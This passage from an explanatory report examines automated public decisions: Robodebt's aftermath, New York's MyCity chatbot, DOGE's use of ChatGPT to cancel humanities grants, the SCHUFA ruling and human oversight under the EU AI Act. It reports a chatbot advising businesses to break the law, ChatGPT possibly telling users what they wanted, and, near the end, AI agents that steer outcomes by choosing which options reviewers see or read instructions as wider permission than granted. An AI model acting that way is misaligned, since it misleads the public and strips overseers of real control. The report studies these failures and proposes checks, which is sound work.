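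SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the $1.763 billion in withdrawn debts. If the figure was calculated that way, about $1 billion of it is money the government had demanded but never collected. These sums don't measure the harm to the people involved, some of whom went without food and some of whom died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

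Compensation could have counted as income and reduced a recipient's later benefits. Parliament prevented this in September 2026 with a law that exempts the payments from income tests and tax, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) report. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the class action was still disputing its own payout in August 2026, when it went to an appeals court.

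### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission made 56 recommendations. Recommendation 17.1 called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Australia's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56, some only in principle.

Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, met 46 interested groups and individuals, and received more than 40 submissions. On its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) page, updated in August 2025, the department promises to use the feedback to carry out recommendation 17.1. In July 2026, three years after the Commission reported, the framework appeared again on a list of the government's AI safety priorities, still to be developed. Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating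 the use of ADM within federal agencies*, reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill on automated decisions on 7 September 2026, and it reached its second reading in the House of Representatives the same day. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Australian legislation, provides a machine-written summary. Under the bill, agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and let a human override high-risk systems. They would generally be forbidden to automate discretionary judgements. The bill would also create a public register of systems and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman the power to audit them. The page lists the bill as still before parliament.

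Discretion is also a central concern of the parliamentary committees that examine new laws. OPC tells officials to expect questions about whether a system will make discretionary decisions, whether it will apply fixed criteria where each case needs its own judgement, and whether the Attorney-General's Department has been consulted. These questions are sensible, but they would probably not have caught Robodebt. Dividing a year's income by 26 involves no discretion, and the committees review legislation, whereas the government started averaging without a law that authorised it.

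The other parts of Chaney's bill fit the case better. A risk assessment would have required someone to write down how the system determined income. A proper explanation would have told Mia that Centrelink had divided her annual income by 26, so she could have seen the mistake at once. The Ombudsman could have compared the formula with the statute in an audit, but this would have helped only if someone had to act on the result.

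### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services. Business owners could type a question and get an answer from a language model running on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active false information* (2024).

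In spring 2024, reporters from The Markup, a technology news outlet, asked the chatbot basic questions about city rules and compared its answers with the law. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* recounts that the chatbot told them a business could go cashless, although New York has banned cashless shops since 2020. The reporters concluded that the chatbot frequently advised businesses to break the law.

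The city's technology office replied that the site clearly marked the chatbot as a test version and told users to check its answers. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but kept the chatbot online. He argued that it needed real-world use to improve, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal* (2024) reported. The city also strengthened the warning on the page to tell visitors not to treat the answers as legal advice, even though the service promised business owners trusted information about the rules.

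A later audit of the MyCity system by the New York City Comptroller found that the chatbot still appeared "unable to provide accurate or consistent information". In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced that he would end it to save money. It had cost about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot that was caught telling businesses* (2026). By early February the chatbot had been replaced by a notice that the test had ended, as Futurism's *Fight City Hall* reported.

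MyCity did less damage than Robodebt because it made no decisions. A wrong answer didn't change anyone's legal position and could cause harm only if a business owner acted on it. But both governments relied on the public to catch errors. Australians had to find old payslips to disprove debts based on averaged income, and New York business owners had to look up the law to check a chatbot that was meant to save them that work.

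### Which checks would have caught these faults?

Robodebt's software divided income by the number of fortnights, applied a benefit formula and subtracted. No two of those steps contradict each other, so a solver given only the software's rules would have reported no conflict.

The result changes if the solver also receives the statute. Let $y_i$ be a person's real income in fortnight $i$. The check then asks whether any set of incomes makes the two calculations differ:

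$$\text{is there some } (y_1, \ldots, y_{26}) \text{ with } \sum_{i=1}^{26} b(y_i) \neq 26 \times b\!\left(\frac{y_1 + \cdots + y_{26}}{26}\right)?$$

Mia's year is one such set, and a solver would find another like it almost immediately. But the comparison works only if somebody encodes the statute independently. A programmer who believed that the law allowed averaging would put the same average on both sides of the comparison, and the solver would find no difference. The missing proof is also harder to encode than the arithmetic, because a formula for the benefit doesn't include the evidence that an official needs before claiming a debt.

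An AI tool like Virginia's, which compares regulations with statutes, might have missed the fault for a different reason. The averaging was in the software, which the tool would not have examined. If officials had given it a description of the software, whether it found the fault could have depended on the wording. "Calculates fortnightly income from tax data" sounds much like the statute, while "Divides annual income by 26 and uses the result unless the person disproves it" reveals both departures from the law.

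A simple test would have exposed the problem without a solver or a language model. Centrelink could have taken a few hundred people whose fortnightly earnings it had already confirmed from payslips, run the software on their tax totals alone, and counted the false debts. Even one invented case like Mia's would have been enough, as long as whoever checked the result knew the correct debt was zero.

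MyCity's wrong rule was not written down anywhere. The model could have produced it even if all 2,000 of the city's web pages were correct and consistent, so a search for conflicts among them would not have found it. The city had to test the model's answers instead, for example by turning each prohibition in its business rules into a question, such as "May my shop refuse cash?"

It would also have had to ask each question many times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the chatbot answers the cash question wrongly one time in ten. A tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error. Asking 20 times, independently, lowers that chance to $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

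| Check | Robodebt | MyCity |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the system's own rules | Would pass | Would miss an error that appears only in the answers |
| Comparison with the law | Would find the fault if the comparison covered the actual formula | Would find the fault if it covered the answers |
| Cases with known outcomes | One irregular worker is enough | Needs many questions, each asked repeatedly |
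| Proof needed for each decision | Would block debts that rest only on an average | Does not apply, because the chatbot decides nothing |
| Review of appeals and complaints | Would find the fault after the first tribunal losses | Would find the fault once users or reporters complain |

Both governments learned of the faults years before they shut the systems down. An agency could prevent such delays by deciding before launch what will trigger a suspension. If one tribunal decision goes against a debt system's formula, the agency could suspend all new debts that depend on the formula until it wins an appeal or changes the software. An agency running a chatbot could switch off a topic after one confirmed wrong answer about a legal duty and send users to the official page. Someone outside the project should have the power to enforce these rules, because the people running a system may have promised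 the savings it is meant to deliver.

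## What happens when the wrong body makes the decision?

The debts that Robodebt raised from averages alone had no legal basis, whoever signed the letters. A decision can also fail because the wrong people made it, even if the letter carries the right official's name. In April 2025, notices bearing the name of Michael McDonald, acting chairman of the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), abruptly ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled on 7 May that staff from DOGE, the group behind SweetREX, had made the decisions without the authority to do so.

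### Who had power over the grants?

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's Chairperson, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Before approving or rejecting an application, the Chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the Chairperson and 26 private members. The Council may let the Chairperson decide alone on grants of $30,000 or less, but it reviews those decisions afterwards.

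The statute has less detail on what happens after an award. If the Chairperson finds that a recipient has substantially failed to fulfil the grant's purposes, the Chairperson may, for example, count this against the recipient's future applications. A federal regulation also lets an agency terminate an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could remember only a couple of terminations in roughly two decades, which involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

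DOGE had no comparable power. The President's executive orders directed its teams to advise agency heads and left grant decisions to those heads. In a separate case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

### How ChatGPT supplied the reasons

McMahon's account of the process has five main steps:

1. NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A". The rating showed how far each grant involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or other subjects that the President's executive orders opposed.
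2. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE received these ratings in March 2025. Neither had previously worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the project descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay".
3. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that staff had rated N/A and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters.
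4. Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings in lists of grants to cancel. He sent the lists to McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons.
5. DOGE staff drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's name as the signature and sent them from email addresses outside the NEH.

Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications, and Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT. The words "at all" also meant that a very slight connection to DEI was enough for a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house and for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It answered yes for talks on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme of war-themed reading for veterans in West Texas. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended because of a DEI label.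 Only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden remained.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what its users wanted and supplied it. That is possible, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any cultural project relates to somebody's heritage. Fox could have told the two explanations apart by asking again with a definition of DEI and without "at all".

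McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that funding should continue wherever the stated reason showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation.

### Why the signature did not count

The case fell outside the ordinary route for challenging a federal agency, so the plaintiffs had to meet a strict test. They had to show that no statute ruled out court review, that they had no other adequate way to bring the claim, and that the officials had plainly exceeded their powers. The government helped them with the second requirement by arguing elsewhere that DOGE was not an "agency" under the freedom of information law, which implied that the usual law on challenging agencies did not cover DOGE either.

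On the third requirement, the government argued that McDonald had been the final decision-maker. McDonald testified that he had been, and his name was on every notice. McMahon weighed this against what people had written and done at the time. A few days before the terminations, Fox told McDonald that "we will carry these plans out before the end of the week" and asked him to let DOGE know if he was "no longer interested". McDonald could not explain why some grants were on the list to keep and others were not. The NEH's director of research programmes wrote that "this was not an agency decision". McMahon called the signature a "fig leaf" and concluded that McDonald's only real decision had been to let DOGE use his name.

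Congress had given DOGE no power over these grants, so there was no statutory power for DOGE to misread. The executive orders couldn't supply that power, because a President can't use an order to transfer a power that Congress gave to someone else. McMahon held that the terminations were *ultra vires* and had no legal effect.

A check of formal delegation chains would probably have passed the notices, because they carried the name of the official with the power. Even after the ruling, Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, wrote that McDonald had sent the letters. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) described the notices as signed by the chairperson, though it added that DOGE had drafted and sent them.

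The plaintiffs could prove who had decided only because they obtained the internal records. In July 2025, before they had those records, McMahon found that they were unlikely to win on the question of DOGE's power. The government at first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more.

An appeals court could still disagree about the evidence. McMahon decided the case without a trial, ruling that the documents contradicted McDonald's testimony too clearly to leave a genuine dispute. Another judge might think that sworn testimony from the official concerned deserved a trial. But the 1 April email would be hard to explain away, and Wolfson admitted that it was "hard to reconcile" with the claim that McDonald had the final say.

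### Findings that don't depend on who decided

McMahon also held that the terminations violated the Constitution. They breached the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because DOGE had targeted grants for the views it thought they expressed and for their association with the Biden administration. They breached the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose what to cancel. Fox testified, for example, that a documentary on an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

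These findings concern the reasons for the terminations, whereas the *ultra vires* finding concerns the power to make them. Changing the facts separates the two:

| Changed facts | Did the decision-maker have the power? | Would the constitutional findings still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE staff read every application, then end the same grants for the same reasons | No | Yes |
| DOGE staff end only grants whose recipients broke the terms | No | Probably not |
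| The Chairperson studies each grant and ends it because of its viewpoint | The objection to DOGE disappears, but the statute may still not allow it | Yes |

ChatGPT mattered mainly to the constitutional claims. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, but McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with the reason ChatGPT generated for ending it.

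The government argued more broadly that it had lawfully carried out the President's directives and cut discretionary spending. It also argued that this was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. McMahon replied that the plaintiffs were challenging the legality of the terminations, not asking for payment. She accepted that a new administration may change what it funds in future, within the law.

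In line with that distinction, the ruling requires the government to withdraw the notices but doesn't order it to pay anyone. The Authors Guild (2026), a writers' association that led one of the two lawsuits, warned its members that they might need a separate case to get their money.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. In the meantime, McMahon ordered 2.5% of the grant money to be held back for possible lawyers' fees. ACLS (2026), a federation of scholarly organisations, explained after the ruling that the plaintiffs in the other lawsuit have their own appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

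### When a credit score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union had faced a similar question about private companies in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, which it decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will repay a loan, and sells the score to lenders. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the lender made the decision.

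Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from certain automated decisions. It applies when three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, a brief look by a bank employee might have taken the case outside Article 22, leaving a gap in OQ's protection. SCHUFA would not have had to explain an automated decision, because officially it had not made one, and the lender could not have explained it, because it didn't know how the score worked.

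The Court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

Such scoring can be lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The Court doubted that the German law on scoring met the conditions for such a law, but left that question to the German court.

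### A shared test with different legal bases

Both courts looked past the person or company that formally announced the outcome and asked who had settled it in substance. They did so for different legal reasons:

| | Humanities grants | SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced the outcome | The NEH's acting chairman, on paper | The lender |
| Who decided in substance | DOGE staff | The credit agency, if the lender draws strongly on its score |
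| Main evidence | Emails and testimony about one set of decisions | How lenders generally respond to a low score |
| Legal basis | Congress gave the power to someone else | People have a right to protection from solely automated decisions |
| Is automation essential? | No | Yes |
| Result | The terminations have no legal effect | The agency needs a legal exception and must provide safeguards |

SCHUFA didn't need a statutory power to calculate a score, because private companies may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid. A public body, however, needs a source for its power. DOGE would have had no power over the grants even if it had used a perfect model, or no model at all.

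The two rulings also treat the formal decision-maker differently. McMahon gave McDonald's signature no effect. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, an agency can be responsible for an automated decision made earlier in the process, even when another company takes the final step. The court did not hold that the lender's refusal was void or that the lender had decided nothing.

### What must a human overseer be able to do?

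Organisations often respond to worries about automation by having a person approve each outcome. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and deciding whether people may receive or keep essential public benefits, but not issuing street fair permits.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and watch for faults. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a recommendation, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it. The Act warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

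Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An employee who may comment on a recommendation but has to accept it doesn't meet this requirement.

"Authority" in Article 26 means the power to oversee the AI system, which is narrower than the legal power to make the decision. A clerk in the invented city could have authority to stop the permit agent and overrule its recommendations, but still have no power to approve a fair. McDonald, by contrast, was legally the official who could act for the NEH, but in practice he could not stop DOGE. A valid and well-supervised decision needs both legal power and the practical ability to intervene.

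These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, they now start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates. But Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so credit agencies can't wait until 2027 to deal with the SCHUFA judgment.

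The Act also exempts a listed system from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment and does not materially influence the outcome. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring systems do.

### How often do reviewers say no?

Poland once used an automated system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019). Staff left results unchanged partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors. In 2018, the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not just a minister's regulation, had to specify the data used for profiling.

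Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a domestic violence victim will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. By contrast, the Associated Press reported in 2022 that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with a screening tool's risk scores about a third of the time.

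A low rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. Reviewers reverse a share $c$ of its wrong recommendations and, by mistake, a share $f$ of its right ones. The rate at which they overturn it is

$$ec + (1-e)f.$$

Reviewers who add no errors of their own will correct 5% of the tool's outputs if it is wrong 5% of the time and they catch every error, or if it is wrong half the time and they catch only a tenth of the errors.

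A reviewer's ability to refuse matters more than how often the reviewer refuses. Wolfson testified that under the NEH's ordinary process, Chairpersons accepted the Council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review behind them. Several groups of experts had already studied each application, and the Chairperson was free to disagree. In April 2025 McDonald received one-line reasons from an unnamed source, and when he disagreed, DOGE overruled him.

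The time spent on each case can also show whether a person or the software made the decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, used an automated system to reject over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, the software in effect made those decisions, because nobody can weigh a patient's medical file in 1.2 seconds.

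To learn whether review works, an organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong. This was possible with the Allegheny tool because a fault had made it display incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. These workers could check the score against other information about the family.

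A permit office could run the same test deliberately by adding a few invented applications with faulty recommendations to the Deputy's queue, set up so that they can't produce real permits. If the Deputy approved nine out of ten, the office would know that the Deputy's signature added very little as a check.

### Does choosing the options amount to deciding?

A reviewer who reads every file carefully can still have little influence if someone else chose the files. *Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) argues that in many regulated fields where decisions are hard to reverse, this is often a bigger risk than poor reasoning or bad goals. It defines selection power as the ability to influence an outcome by shaping the options, choosing which of them people see, and framing the reasons for each.

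An AI agent may present only some of the permissible options, and the person can choose only from those. If the agent leaves out the best one, even a perfect reviewer can't choose it. Checking each presented option against the rules doesn't solve this, because they may all pass even if the agent has left out every lawful option it disfavours.

Suppose 60 organisers submit lawful applications to hold fairs on the city's 20 summer Saturdays. The agent shows the Deputy the 25 it considers best, and the Deputy studies them and approves 20. The Deputy has turned down five applicants and the agent 35. If refusing a permit requires the Deputy's power, the agent made seven-eighths of the refusals without that power. The 35 may not even receive a refusal letter that they could appeal.

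DOGE used all three forms of selection power over the NEH grants. It drew up the lists, chose what McDonald saw and supplied the reasons. Cancellation was also the default, as deletion was in SweetREX, so McDonald had to argue for each grant he wanted to save.

Treating every shortlist as a decision would take the argument too far. Officials have always relied on staff to gather information and narrow the choices, and the Carltona principle accepts some of this help. The NEH's own experts influence the Chairperson in the same way, with the approval of Congress. McMahon's ruling also depends on the fact that DOGE rejected McDonald's changes and sent the notices itself. If McDonald had been able to restore any grant he chose, the case for calling DOGE the decision-maker would have been much weaker. The SCHUFA judgment is closer to the argument, because under it a score can count as a decision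 even though the lender is free to ignore it.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose taking the selection away from the agent. A separate system generates the options, and a fixed procedure narrows them using random numbers the agent can't predict. In tests on financial scenarios, this stopped an agent from dictating the outcome, although some options still came up more often than others. Random selection would be a bad fit for a permit office, because applicants have a right to expect the city to treat similar cases the same way.

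The office could use chance to check the agent instead. The Deputy would see a list of all 60 applications and could call up any of them. If there were time to read only 10 of the 35 that the agent had set aside, the Deputy should pick those 10 at random. If the agent had wrongly excluded four of the 35, the chance of missing all four would be

$$\frac{25 \times 24 \times 23 \times 22}{35 \times 34 \times 33 \times 32} \approx 0.24,$$

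so the Deputy would find at least one about three times out of four. One wrongly excluded application would be reason enough to read the rest.

The Deputy's approval should also name each permit it covers, because an instruction like "Approve the good ones" would leave the agent to choose the permits. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them broader permission than anyone had granted.
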